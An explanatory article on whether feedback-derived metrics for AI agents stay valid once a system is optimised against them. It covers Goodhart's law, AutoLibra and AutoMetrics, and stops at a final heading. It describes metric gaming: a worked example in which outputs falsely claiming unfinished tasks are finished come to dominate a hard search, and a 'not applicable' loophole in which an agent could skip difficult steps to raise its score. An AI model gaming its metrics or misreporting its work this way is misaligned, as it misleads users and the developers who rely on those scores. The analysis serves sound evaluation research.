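# Do metrics built from human feedback still measure user experience once a system is optimised against them?

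## How feedback becomes a metric, and why optimisation can break it

A feedback-derived metric is a score that developers compute from people's comments, ratings or behaviour, or get from a model built to predict those reactions. Companies that build chatbots and AI agents (programs in which a language model takes a series of actions, such as browsing websites or running code) use these scores to measure whether a new version serves people better than the old one. They also optimise against the scores, which means changing the system to raise them.

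In that second role the metric is a proxy. Developers tune the system to raise it, hoping that user experience, which is harder to measure, will improve too. User experience here means how well the system serves its users, in their own judgement, both at the time and after they have seen the results. Asking users about this after every small change to a prompt would be slow and expensive, while a computed score is quick. But a score that tracks user experience well before tuning can track it badly afterwards.

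### One complaint, from comment to target

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for turning written comments into scores. It illustrates the method with a comment from a study of people working alongside AI agents. A person who had planned a holiday with an agent wrote that the itinerary was good and consistent, "although it froze on the last couple of minutes."

The comment already leaves out most of the experience. It describes only two of the many things in the session, and not how a 20-day plan for the Maldives would have worked out in practice. People who gave up halfway may have written nothing.

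A language model then splits the comment into what Zhu and colleagues call aspects. Each aspect consists of one of the agent's behaviours, the user's remark about it, and a plus or minus sign. The itinerary gets a plus and the freeze gets a minus. The user had weighed one against the other ("pretty good", "although"), but the signs do not record that weighing or how bad the freeze was.

Next, a second model sorts the aspects from many comments into groups. Another user had praised an agent for writing and running a Python script quickly, and this praise goes in the same group as the complaint about freezing, as the opposite end of the same dimension. The model writes a definition for the group, with good and bad examples, which gives an induced metric for how quickly an agent responds. The category is sensible, but a frozen screen is a different sort of problem from a slow script, and from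 this point on the definition replaces this user's specific complaint.

An LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to score another system's output against stated criteria, applies the definition. Developers give it the definition and the transcript of a session, and it returns a verdict, which in AutoLibra is +1, −1 or "not applicable". (Some judges use a rubric, a list of criteria, usually weighted, and add up the points.) Judges are popular because they are cheap and also, as Zhu and colleagues argue, because classifying a finished session is easier than getting through one, which takes many decisions in a row. But a judge has only the transcript, which may not show a freeze if it does not record pauses. Judges also react to features outside the criteria. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) cites studies in which LLM judges preferred longer answers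 and responded to citations and formatting whether or not the content was correct.

Averaging or summing the verdicts over many interactions then gives a system-level metric, a score for the whole system. AutoLibra divides the number of sessions rated +1 by the number rated either +1 or −1. If the judge marks 30 of 100 sessions as prompt (+1), 10 as not prompt (−1) and 60 as not applicable, the score is 75%. The score is the same whether the ten failures are spread evenly or all belong to people with long documents. It also excludes the "not applicable" sessions, so on a metric such as the quality of search terms, an agent can avoid losing points by no longer searching.

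An average can hide differences between groups of users. In *PROXIMA*, Amudala (2026) gives the example that a rise in video watch time may predict that new users will stay, but that heavy users are fatigued and will leave. Amudala simulated 30 experiments on data from a short-video platform. Early engagement gave the right launch decision in 97% of them, but in 68% of the comparisons by user group it pointed the opposite way from the long-term result for all users. Because Amudala didn't compare each group's early signal with that same group's long-term result, the 68% figure shows that groups differ a great deal, but not how often the signal was wrong for the people in them.

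The last step is to make the average a target. Zhu and colleagues did this for a text game and for web browsing, but not for the holiday-planning agent, so the step is hypothetical for the complaint about freezing. Someone would change the agent and keep the change if the promptness score rose. They would not have to ask the original user, or any other user, whether the agent had stopped freezing.

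### Three links, and what validity means for them

Each of the three steps from the holiday planner to the tuned agent can fail separately. The first, from experience to feedback, fails when people do not report what matters to them, or report it before they know how things turned out. The second, from feedback to metric, fails when the grouping, the definition, the judge or the average distorts what people did report. The third, from metric to optimised system, fails when the tuned system produces outputs on which the score no longer means what it used to.

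Fixing one link does not fix the others. Even a perfect judge of promptness cannot recover a complaint that nobody wrote down, and a metric that matched users' judgments on last month's sessions may no longer match them once the system has been optimised to score well.

Psychologists developed terms for the first two kinds of problem when they began testing traits, such as personality, that nobody can observe directly. Content validity means that a measure covers all the important parts of what it is supposed to measure. A set of metrics for a travel agent would lack it if none of them checked whether the connections are feasible. Criterion validity is agreement between a metric and an accepted standard, such as human ratings. Construct validity means that the score captures the abstract quality it is named after, and only that quality. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled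 Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways to lose construct validity. The measure may cover only part of the quality, or the score may rise because of something irrelevant, such as superficial fluency or length.

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats content and criterion validity as ways of assessing construct validity, while *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) keeps the three separate. The difference matters little here. *Measurement to Meaning* makes the more useful point that validity depends on the claim somebody makes with a score as well as on the score. For example, a score of 75% directly supports the claim "The judge found the agent prompt in three quarters of the sessions where promptness applied", but "The agent serves its users well" needs much more evidence.

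Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 published benchmarks for language models and found that 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting. Benchmarks are not metrics built from human feedback, so these figures are no more than a rough guide to how often developers supply such evidence.

The standard way to establish criterion validity is to give a test, obtain an independent measure of the criterion on the same subjects, and compute the correlation between the two (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955). When the test is a metric for an AI system, the "subjects" are the system's outputs. Optimisation changes those outputs, so the correlation describes outputs that the tuned system may no longer produce. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) singles out a predictive form of criterion validity, which is whether a score forecasts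 performance in real deployment. That is closer to what a developer needs, but a score can forecast performance well for systems that weren't tuned to it and still fail for one that was. Developers also need validity under optimisation, which means that a metric still measures its target on the outputs a system produces after being optimised for that metric.

### Ways of optimising a system

Developers have several ways to push a system towards high scores, and some can push it further than others. Optimisation pressure is how far the system is pushed, which can be measured by the number of candidates compared or training steps taken.

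Prompt editing changes the instructions that the system receives without changing the model itself. A person or another model rewrites the instructions, runs the system on some tasks and keeps the wording that scores best. The optimisation pressure grows with the number of wordings they try, so a human editor who tests a handful exerts little, and an automated search through thousands exerts much more. Even then, the model can only do things that some instruction can elicit.

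Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, changing its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In the variant relevant here, developers have the system produce many outputs, score them, keep the best and train the model to imitate those. Zhu and colleagues kept the 10% of web-browsing sessions with the highest summed scores. One round makes the model behave more like its own highest-scoring outputs. A second round repeats this with the changed model, so the shift accumulates.

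Reinforcement learning uses the score in training itself. The model generates outputs, a judge or another scoring program gives each a number called the reward, and training adjusts the weights to make high-reward outputs more likely and low-reward outputs less likely. This repeats, often for thousands of steps. Each step starts from the model as the previous step left it, so the process can reach outputs that the original model would almost never have produced. Of the three methods, reinforcement learning generally applies the most optimisation pressure.

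These procedures have access only to the score, not to user experience, so they treat an output that scores well through a trick the same as one that scores equally well by being good. Metric gaming means raising the proxy in ways that do not improve, or that harm, what it stands for. The term does not imply intent.

### Goodhart's law and its four mechanisms

The economist Charles Goodhart remarked in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, that a regularity found in past data tends to break down when someone uses it "for control purposes." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave the idea its familiar form, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure. This works as a warning, but it does not explain why the regularity breaks down or how soon. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this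 breakdown.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form, and nobody can avoid it. Any imperfect metric equals the goal plus some error, so choosing the highest score also favours errors that raise the score. Suppose a company tries twenty versions of an assistant on small groups of users and releases the one with the most thumbs-up. That version is probably better than average, but it was probably also tested on users who were easier to please. The company was still right to choose it, but should expect its approval to fall somewhat after release.

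In extremal Goodhart, selection moves the system into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal does not hold. Suppose users rate 200-word replies above 50-word ones, and a developer fits a metric to those ratings that scores longer replies higher. The metric is accurate within the observed range, but a system optimised hard against it will write 3,000-word replies, a length no user has rated. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the metric was a simplification that happened to fit the ordinary range from cases where the world itself works differently beyond some threshold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and adds that extremal Goodhart is harder to anticipate because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

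Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the metric in a way that doesn't affect the goal. For example, satisfied users might often type "thanks". If the developer then makes the assistant end every answer by inviting thanks, the count will rise but users will be no happier, because the original correlation existed only because satisfaction led users to say thanks.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. The public leaderboard Chatbot Arena ranks models by the votes of visitors, who compare two anonymous answers to their own question. Landgrebe and Smith report a finding by Singh and colleagues that some companies privately tested many variants of a model there and published only the best result. These companies wanted a high rank, even though the operators wanted the ranking to reflect quality. The tactic also involves regressional Goodhart, because publishing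 the best of many results deliberately selects for lucky scores.

A forum post, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional effect does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is fair as a point about the law's history, but the regressional case still matters to anyone who tunes a system. It is the mildest failure, because the system still improves, though by less than its scores suggest. Extremal and causal failures can make the system worse.

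El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, formalise a similar distinction. The weak version of Goodhart's law applies when over-optimising the metric is useless for the true goal, and the strong version when it does harm. They prove that which version applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, that is, on how often the metric is wrong by a very large amount. A long tail makes harm more likely. A developer who knows only the typical size of a judge's errors therefore can't tell which version applies.

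### A worked example

In this invented example, U is the user's experience of an output and M is the metric's score for it. For ordinary outputs, U = z and M = z + e, where z is the quality of the output and e is the metric's error. Both z and e are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1. One output in 100 uses a trick, such as telling the user that an unfinished task is finished, which raises the judge's score but makes the user's experience much worse. For these outputs, U = z − 2 and M = z + e + 4.

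The correlation between M and U is 0.61 over all outputs and 0.71 among ordinary outputs alone. Many developers would accept a metric with these correlations, and they could defend that choice by the usual standard of criterion validity.

Now let the system produce several candidates and keep the one with the highest M.

| Candidates compared | Average score M of the winner | Average experience U of the winner | Winners that use the trick | Average U if the trick did not exist |
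|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 1% | 0 |
| 10 | 2.4 | +0.85 | 8% | +1.09 |
| 100 | 4.3 | +0.30 | 46% | +1.77 |
| 1,000 | 6.2 | −0.68 | 94% | +2.29 |

With ten candidates, user experience improves by most of what it could have gained without the trick. With a thousand, users are worse off than if the developer had picked an output at random, even though the score is at its highest. Training experiments with rubric rewards have produced the same rise and fall.

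The last column shows the regressional effect alone. Without the trick, half of the winner's score is error on average, so U is half of M, but U still grows as the number of candidates increases. The trick causes the damage because tricked outputs are concentrated among the highest scores. An ordinary output scores above 4 about once in 430 tries, while a tricked one does so half the time. So although only 1% of outputs are tricked, they make up roughly two thirds of those that score above 4, which is where a hard search ends up.

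In this example, more optimisation pressure does not keep lowering U indefinitely. At 10,000 candidates, the winner's average U recovers to about −0.2, because nearly every winner now uses the trick and the search has begun to choose the better outputs among those that do. The theorem of El-Mhamdi and Hoang concerns the tails of the error distribution, whereas the errors here are clustered and have no long tail. Users are still worse off than they would be without the trick, when the average U would be about +2.7.

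A validation study beforehand would probably have missed the problem. If the developer had drawn 50 outputs at random and asked people to rate them, the sample would have contained no tricked outputs in about 60% of cases. In most of the rest it would have contained only one, which is easy to dismiss as an outlier. A larger sample would have estimated the correlation of 0.61 more precisely but would not have revealed the −0.68. The problem shows up when people judge the outputs that the optimisation selected. To check the proxy on those outputs, the developer needs a reference measure, which is an independent measure kept out of the optimisation.

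## AutoLibra: metrics made by clustering written comments

AutoLibra, the method behind the holiday-planning example, can build a set of metrics from one comment on each of about 80 runs of an agent. Zhu and colleagues first tested whether the metrics matched comments they had set aside, then tuned agents to raise the scores. They compared the scores with task success, meaning whether the agent won the game or finished the web task. Success mostly rose with the scores, so the metrics were useful targets within the range they tried. They did not ask users whether the tuned agents served them better.

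### From comments to metrics

Users wrote the comments in only one environment, CoGym, where people work alongside an agent on tasks such as travel planning. Zhu and colleagues reused those users' remarks on 197 sessions. For every other environment, five of the paper's authors read records of the agent's runs and wrote the comments themselves. They covered 100 runs each from Sotopia, where agents act out social situations, and from WebArena and WebVoyager, where agents browse websites. They wrote one comment per run, and each took less than five minutes.

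These annotators were instructed to name specific good or bad behaviours and to avoid general remarks such as "The agent is good at solving the task". Specific remarks are easier to turn into metrics, but general remarks are closer to a judgement of the whole experience.

OpenAI's GPT-4o then splits each comment into aspects, using the full record of the run to find the behaviour each remark refers to. Most comments yield one or two aspects. The procedure is based on thematic analysis, in which social scientists label passages of interviews and then sort the labels into themes.

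Zhu and colleagues first tried sorting the aspects with K-means, a standard statistical method. A model converts each aspect into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, and K-means divides these lists into a chosen number of groups around central points. The groups mostly followed the tasks instead of the behaviours. Zhu and colleagues don't explain why, but a likely reason is that two remarks about flights share more words and subject matter than a remark about a slow flight search shares with one about a slow Python script. The slowness, which a metric should measure, is only a small part of each text.

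Zhu and colleagues therefore gave the sorting to another OpenAI model, o3-mini. They told it to group only very similar behaviours, but not to tie a group to one website or character. Each metric's definition comes with examples of good and bad behaviour. When they removed these examples, the metrics' match with users' comments fell by up to 30% on CoGym.

AutoLibra uses o3-mini as the LLM judge. It weights all metrics equally, whereas some other methods use regression to fit each metric's weight to people's ratings.

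### Coverage and redundancy

Zhu and colleagues reuse the comments to test the metrics. GPT-4o compares the aspects of each comment with the judge's verdicts on the same run. It may match praise only with a +1 and complaints only with a −1. Coverage is the share of aspects that have a matching verdict. Redundancy is the share of +1 and −1 verdicts that match nothing the person wrote.

Take three invented sessions with a travel agent and three metrics.

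| Session | What the user wrote | Promptness | Plan quality | Clear messages | Remarks matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Consistent plan (+), froze at the end (−) | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 of 2 |
| B | Impossible connection (−) | +1 | −1 | n/a | 1 of 1 |
| C | Quick (+), asked before paying (+) | +1 | +1 | +1 | 1 of 2 |

Three of the users' five remarks have a match, so coverage is 60%. The other two are unmatched for different reasons. In session A, a promptness metric exists, but the judge missed the freeze. In session C, no metric deals with asking permission. Coverage does not distinguish between these failures. Of the judge's eight verdicts other than "not applicable", five match no remark, so redundancy is 62.5%.

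If we add a metric for asking permission and the judge gives it +1 in all three sessions, coverage rises to 80%. Redundancy rises slightly to 64%, because seven of the 11 verdicts are now unmatched. Adding a fifth metric for correct spelling, also scored +1 in every session, leaves coverage at 80% and raises redundancy to 71%.

To choose the number of metrics, Zhu and colleagues generate 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics each, keep the sets whose coverage is within 1% of the best, and pick the least redundant. They then repeat the search with up to two metrics more or fewer than the chosen set until the scores settle, normally within three rounds. In the travel example, this rule would choose the set of four. More elaborate search methods, including genetic algorithms, gave no better results.

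High redundancy is not necessarily a fault, because users don't comment on everything. If six metrics apply to a run and people mention one and a half things on average, at least 75% of the verdicts must go unmatched, even if every verdict is correct. Neither score accounts for severity. In the example, the impossible connection could ruin a holiday, but it counts as much as the remark about speed.

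### How well the metrics matched the comments

Coverage reached at most 60% on Sotopia and 88% on both WebArena and WebVoyager, and it levelled off at six to ten metrics. On Sotopia, two in five of the annotators' remarks therefore had no matching verdict, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to the variety of the tasks.

The search for metrics is itself an optimisation, with coverage as the proxy. Choosing the best of 20 sets favours those that happen to suit the comments at hand, a small-scale case of regressional Goodhart. Zhu and colleagues guarded against this by setting aside 20% of the runs, and coverage there was less than 5% lower. The metrics therefore fit new comments by the same people on the same kind of agent nearly as well as the comments used to build them. Repeating the coverage calculation on an agent tuned to score well on the metrics would be a harder and useful test.

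People also reviewed 40 of the language models' results for each step and environment, and marked each result as fully correct or not.

| Step | CoGym | Sotopia | WebArena | WebVoyager | Baba-Is-AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting comments into aspects | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Judging runs | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Matching verdicts to aspects | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

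These rates are high, but each cell has only 40 results, so the gap between 0.85 and 0.90 is two results. The reviewers also saw the model's answer before saying whether they agreed, and people may accept a plausible answer that they would not have reached themselves. If errors at the three steps were independent, all three steps would be correct in about 79% of cases. Nobody reviewed the sorting step directly, because reading and grouping more than 400 aspects would have taken too long. Zhu and colleagues treat good coverage as indirect evidence that the groups make sense.

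AutoLibra also compared its metrics with categories that experts had drawn up for the same environments. In CoGym, nine AutoLibra metrics corresponded to the experts' five types of failure. In WebVoyager, AutoLibra split the experts' broad category "navigation stuck" into four more concrete metrics and added a metric for poor search strategy, which the experts had not listed.

The experts attributed 25% of WebVoyager failures to the agent misreading the screen, but AutoLibra produced no metric for this. The annotators had read the runs as text, without screenshots, so they had little chance of noticing these errors. In Sotopia, AutoLibra dropped the experts' categories for relationships and social rules, which Zhu and colleagues explain by the rarity of the behaviours involved. A search that favours small sets of metrics will tend to lose rare complaints, even serious ones. These omissions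 are gaps in content validity, as described in the previous section, and they exist before any tuning begins.

### Tuning a puzzle-game agent by hand

Baba-Is-AI is a simplified version of a puzzle game in which the player pushes word blocks around to change the rules. Breaking up the sentence "wall is stop", for example, lets the player walk through walls. In the 2025 version of their paper, Zhu and colleagues report an experiment in which GPT-4o played it. In each of three rounds, two of them generated 18 runs on 6 of the game's 40 tasks, used AutoLibra to derive metrics from comments on those runs, and rewrote the agent's prompt to raise the metrics "without considering the task success rate". They began a new round once at least one metric had improved by over 30%.

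The average metric score rose from 15.8 to 56.7, and task success rose from 33.3% to 52.7%. The paper's prose also describes a rise in task success from 25% to 55%, while a detailed table (in an appendix of the ICLR 2026 version) shows 30% to 55% on all 40 tasks and 33% to 53% on the 34 tasks not used in the tuning. The 33.3% to 52.7% result evidently refers to those 34 tasks, since its value at every round matches that row of the table after rounding. The 25% starting figure in the prose matches neither row.

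The set of metrics grew from four to nine, with later rounds adding three, then one, then one more. An average over a growing set can change even if the agent doesn't. In the final round, the agent scored 87.9% on the new metric for handling immovable objects, and including that metric raises the round's plain average from 47.8 to 52.3. Zhu and colleagues scored all nine metrics at every round, including rounds before a metric existed, so readers can compare several ways of averaging.

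| Average metric score | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15.8 | 28.2 | 40.7 | 56.7 |
| All nine metrics at every round | 16.2 | 29.1 | 39.5 | 52.3 |
| Only the metrics that existed by that round | 10.8 | 23.9 | 35.8 | 52.3 |
| The original four metrics | 10.8 | 28.8 | 45.6 | 56.1 |

None of these calculations reproduces the published averages, and Zhu and colleagues don't explain how they computed them. But the scores rise steeply however they are averaged, so adding metrics did not create the improvement. However, when AutoLibra adds metrics, it can also extend the old metrics' lists of good and bad behaviours, though it leaves their definitions alone. Those lists affect the verdicts, so a metric with the same name may measure something somewhat different by the third round.

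It is less clear how much of the gain in success came from the metrics. The original prompt contained general tips, such as looking carefully at the level. By the third round it contained solution steps for five types of situation, worked examples, advice on what order to push blocks in, and positions given as coordinates instead of distances from the player. Two people who understood the game wrote all this, and they might have written much of it without metrics, after watching 18 failed runs. The abstract of the 2025 text calls the metrics better targets for prompt writing than the success rate, but the game experiment has no comparison group in which the same people spent the same effort on raising success directly.

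Task success may also have influenced the tuning. Read literally, the pseudocode in the appendix has the editors revise the prompt until the score from playing the game, which is separate from the judge's score, beats the earlier one. This conflicts with the main text and may just be loose notation. If the pseudocode is right, success on the six tuning tasks was part of the target. The 34 other tasks would still show that the improvement carried over to new puzzles, but they would be a less independent check on the metrics.

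Some of the metric gains may also have come without better play. One metric measured whether the agent recognised the win condition, the rule that determines how to win. The new prompt included an example that spelled out the win condition before planning any moves. If the judge could read the agent's reasoning, an agent that copied this habit would score higher even if it played no better. This would be a case of causal Goodhart. We can't tell from the scores whether it happened, although recognition reached 87.5% in the second round, when the agent was winning only 43% of games.

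Zhu and colleagues repeated the procedure on MiniHack, a harder set of dungeon tasks, where success rose from 0% to 12.5% and then 25%. After the first rewrite, the average of the six original metrics fell from about 7% to 3%, even though success had risen. The counts behind these percentages are tiny, so the mismatch is little evidence about the metrics in general. The prompts had a different weakness. One described the goal as always being at the far east of the map, which was true of the corridor task used for tuning. In some other corridor tasks the exit was to the west, so the instruction led the agent the wrong way.

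### Letting a model rewrite the prompt

For the ICLR version, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human editors with a language model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, which also played Baba-Is-AI and ran AutoLibra. Before each of three stages, annotators commented on 18 runs from six tasks. The model then repeatedly played those tasks, received its scores and revised its own prompt. AutoLibra derived five metrics from the comments before the first stage, five more before the second and one more before the third.

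Success across all 40 tasks rose by about 20%, again without anyone optimising for it. A model wrote the prompts this time, which removes the worry about human editors who already knew the solutions. But the same model also judged the results, so a blind spot in it would affect both the prompts and the judgements.

The success rate also dipped in the third stage, when the agent began to overthink. Whether the metrics fell too matters most here. If they did, they were still tracking success, but if they kept rising, the agent was improving at the metrics while getting worse at the game. Zhu and colleagues describe the metrics by their running maximum, which cannot fall, and their cumulative average, which responds slowly to a drop. A plain score for each version of the prompt would have been more informative.

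### Fine-tuning a web agent

The 2025 text also includes an experiment that changed a model's weights. Zhu and colleagues started with a small Llama model that its developers had already trained to browse the web on runs that an LLM judge had selected as successful. In each of three rounds, they commented on 18 runs, updated the metrics, and trained the agent on the 10% of its runs with the highest total metric scores. These runs came from 20 live websites and included none of the WebVoyager tasks used in the final test.

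| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average metric score | 45.9 | 53.8 | 61.3 | 69.9 |
| Task success on WebVoyager | 34.8% | 35.5% | 38.1% | 39.7% |

Unlike the game experiment, this one had a comparison. When Zhu and colleagues selected training runs using only a judge's verdict on whether the agent had reached its goal, neither the metrics nor success improved significantly. This supports their view that detailed metrics can be better targets than a verdict of success or failure. However, the agent had already been through one round of training on that verdict, so a second round may have had less room to improve the agent.

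The metric score rose by 24 points and success by 4.9. The gap alone does not show gaming, because the scales differ. An agent can get better at choosing search terms and avoiding loops without finishing many more tasks, if each task also depends on other steps. But anyone who saw only the metric would have expected a much larger improvement in success.

The proxy and the reference measure also overlapped here. One of the first seven metrics was "Task Goal Achievement", so success on the training tasks was part of the target from the start. Later rounds added five more metrics, including ones for map searches and financial news. Zhu and colleagues list these by name without separate scores, so readers cannot recompute the average on a fixed set of metrics, though they can for the game. The ICLR version leaves the experiment out of its main text.

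### How far the results support the method

Zhu and colleagues argue that task success is too coarse to guide improvement. An agent that solves four of five steps gets the same failing result as one that repeatedly walks into a wall, so a developer can't tell from the result what to fix. They compare success rates to integration tests in software, which check a whole program, and induced metrics to unit tests, which check one part at a time. Their results fit this argument. Success rose on tasks that the metrics had not come from. When they replaced GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from another company, its success rate on the unused game tasks also rose, from 38% to 58%.

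This is reasonable evidence that induced metrics can help developers build more capable agents, but much weaker evidence about user experience. The puzzle-game agent wasn't playing on anyone's behalf, so that experiment had no user experience to measure. Web browsing is closer to something people want done, but benchmark task completion doesn't measure how long the agent took, how clearly it reported the result or whether the person could rely on it later.

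Except in CoGym, Zhu and colleagues wrote the feedback themselves rather than collecting it from users. They acknowledge that, as experts in AI agents, they may notice different things from other people, but they did not study this effect. They did comment on tuned agents, because they wrote new comments on the latest version at the start of every round. However, they used those comments to make more metrics and did not ask whether the agent had become better overall.

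Unlike the other environments, CoGym had real users with tasks they cared about. The agents' most common problem there was poor responsiveness and efficiency, which the judge marked down in 75% of sessions. That metric would have been an obvious one to optimise, and the same kind of users could have said afterwards whether the agent still kept them waiting, but Zhu and colleagues analysed the CoGym agents without tuning them.

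The optimisation pressure was also low. Three rounds of prompt rewriting or of selecting the top tenth of runs correspond to the early rows of the previous section's worked example, where users gain even from a flawed metric. Zhu and colleagues suggest reinforcement learning on the induced metrics as future work. That would optimise agents much more strongly, to the point where a trick that the judge scores highly can dominate their behaviour.

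### The "not applicable" loophole

An agent could exploit the scoring formula because it leaves out runs rated "not applicable". Zhu and colleagues have a sensible reason to exclude these runs, since it would be unfair to judge search terms on a task that needs no search. This possible exploit is an inference from the formula, and they report no agent that used it.

Suppose an agent searches the web in 100 sessions and the judge approves of its search terms in 60 of them, for a score of 60%. After tuning, it searches only in the 50 easiest sessions and answers from memory in the others. If the judge now approves of 45 searches, the score rises to 90%, but users get 15 fewer good searches and 50 answers that this metric doesn't cover. Another metric, such as one for accuracy, might catch the bad answers among those 50, but only if someone had complained about accuracy and the judge could recognise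 the errors.

The fine-tuning experiment is less vulnerable to agents skipping steps to avoid low scores, because it ranked runs by the sum of their scores. If "not applicable" counts as zero, an agent that skips a step avoids a possible −1 but also gives up a possible +1. Skipping then raises the expected total only on steps where the agent would fail more often than succeed, which are the difficult steps where users may need the most help.

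The published game scores show how much the excluded runs can matter. The metric for modifying rules rose from 37.5% to 61.9% in the last round. If the agent played each of the 40 tasks once, 61.9% can only mean 13 good runs out of 21, with the other 19 left out as not applicable. The earlier 37.5% could be 15 out of 40 or, for example, 9 out of 24. So the number of good runs may have fallen while the score rose by 24 points. This could be harmless, because by then the agent had learned to recognise when it did not need to break the wall rule. But the agent could also have been avoiding rule changes it would get wrong. Zhu and colleagues do not give the number of "not applicable" verdicts in each round, which a reader would need to tell the two apart.

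## AutoMetrics: metrics fitted to a small set of ratings

AutoLibra starts from comments that name what an agent did well or badly, but most users leave only a thumbs-up, a rating out of five, or a record of accepting a suggestion. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, build metrics from bare ratings like these and need fewer than 100 of them. With one of the two judge models tested, the scores agreed with people's ratings better than a plain LLM judge's did on all five tasks, though the agreement was modest. The researchers also optimised an airline agent against metrics built this way, and it improved. But the ratings in that experiment came from a database check, so it can't show how people would have judged the agent.

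### From bare ratings to a weighted score

AutoMetrics has four steps: generate, retrieve, regress and report. In the first step, a language model reads some highly rated and some poorly rated outputs and proposes criteria that might explain the difference. By default this yields 17 candidate metrics, all LLM judges. Ten check a single criterion, and five use a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5. One receives rated examples, and one has a prompt that an optimiser has tuned to match the ratings.

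The criteria are guesses about why people gave their ratings. A user who gave a travel plan two out of five may have objected to the price, while the model produces a criterion about the lack of local food. AutoLibra can trace each metric to written remarks, but here there are no remarks to check the guesses against.

The second step adds candidates from a bank of 48 existing metrics. These include formulas for reading difficulty, measures of word overlap with a model answer, and reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. Running all 48 would take a lot of computation, so a search program and then a language model go through the documentation of the existing and new metrics and keep the 30 most relevant to the task.

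The third step, regression, uses the ratings to pick about five of the 30 metrics and weight them. The fourth produces a report with the weights, the correlation with the ratings and the judges' reasoning on individual outputs, so that a developer can see what raises the score. In the 25 runs behind the main results, 103 of the 125 selected metrics were newly generated and 20 of the other 22 were reward models, so the traditional formulas in the bank were rarely chosen.

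### How the ratings set the weights

Ryan and colleagues use partial least squares, a form of regression that still works when there are more metrics than ratings. Let X be a table with one row for each output and one column for each metric, with every column rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Let y be the list of people's ratings and w a list of weights, so that Xw gives each output's weighted score. The method chooses

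w* = arg max cov(Xw, y)², subject to ‖w‖ = 1.

It finds the weights that give the largest covariance between the weighted score and the ratings. Covariance is large when outputs that score above average also tend to be rated above average. The condition ‖w‖ = 1 requires the squares of the weights to add up to 1. Without it, multiplying all the weights by ten would increase the covariance. A last calculation rescales the weighted score to predict the ratings as closely as possible.

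The best weights for this problem are proportional to each metric's correlation with the ratings, because the covariance of a weighted sum with the ratings is the weighted sum of the metrics' covariances with them. If three metrics correlate with the ratings at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, their weights are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Ordinary regression instead separates each metric's contribution from the others', which takes many ratings when the metrics overlap.

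However, partial least squares does not correct for duplicate metrics. If the first two metrics in this example measure the same thing, that thing gets 80% of the total weight, compared with 67% if only one metric measured it. A travel-planning score in the paper's appendix has this problem. Its two most heavily weighted metrics, "Cultural and Local Integration" and "Cultural and Local Experiences", together carry 43% of the weight. "Feasibility and Realism", which covers whether the traveller could complete the itinerary, carries 18%.

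The rubric for the first of these metrics gives its top score to plans with at least five distinctive local experiences and three links. It also lists eating at KFC for Christmas, a Japanese custom, as a tradition worth including. The language model probably took this from a rated plan for a holiday in Japan. An agent optimised for this score could learn to fill every plan with attractions and links, whether or not the traveller had time for them.

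AutoMetrics runs the regression twice, once to rank all the candidates by weight and again to refit the best five. It then drops any newly generated metric with a negative weight, because the language model was supposed to produce metrics that rise with quality. This removes some noise, but it may also remove information, since a negative weight can mean that users dislike something the metric rewards.

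### Why 80 ratings are enough, and how they can mislead

On three datasets, Ryan and colleagues varied the number of ratings from 5 up to 160 or 640. The metrics' correlation with people's ratings on separate test data stopped improving at about 80. One reason is that the ratings are used only to select and weight criteria, which the language model generates from its general knowledge. Each weight depends on one correlation, whose typical chance error is about 1 divided by the square root of the number of ratings. That error is 0.32 with ten ratings, 0.11 with 80 and 0.04 with 640. Beyond 80, more ratings make the weights slightly more accurate, but this rarely changes which of two outputs scores higher.

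So the levelling off is a limit of this method and does not mean that the metrics have captured everything people care about. On code completion, the correlation levelled off while it was still very weak.

With few ratings and many candidate metrics, some metrics will match the ratings by luck. Suppose a developer tests 30 metrics that are unrelated to quality and to each other. The table shows calculated values for the strongest correlation, positive or negative, that any of them would typically have with the ratings.

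| Number of ratings | Typical best correlation among 30 useless metrics |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 |
| 37 | 0.37 |
| 80 | 0.25 |
| 640 | 0.09 |

Real metrics overlap, so these figures are somewhat too high, but the problem does occur in practice. Ryan and colleagues had only 37 ratings for fitting the travel-planning score. On development data, the generated metrics alone reached a correlation of 0.43 with people's ratings, and adding the bank of existing metrics lowered it to 0.33. They attribute the drop to the existing metrics being noisy predictors on an unfamiliar task, which can enter the regression by chance. They therefore leave out the bank when there are fewer than 80 ratings. The software's default limit is 100 examples, according to the AutoMetrics project page, *Automatically generate evaluators that approximate human judgements*.

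The report also includes a warning when the final correlation is not statistically significant (p > 0.05). If the p-value is computed on the same ratings that were used to select the metrics, the warning will often fail to appear. Among 30 useless, independent metrics, there is a 79% chance that at least one has a p-value below 0.05. Computing the p-value on fresh ratings avoids this problem.

### How well the scores match people's ratings

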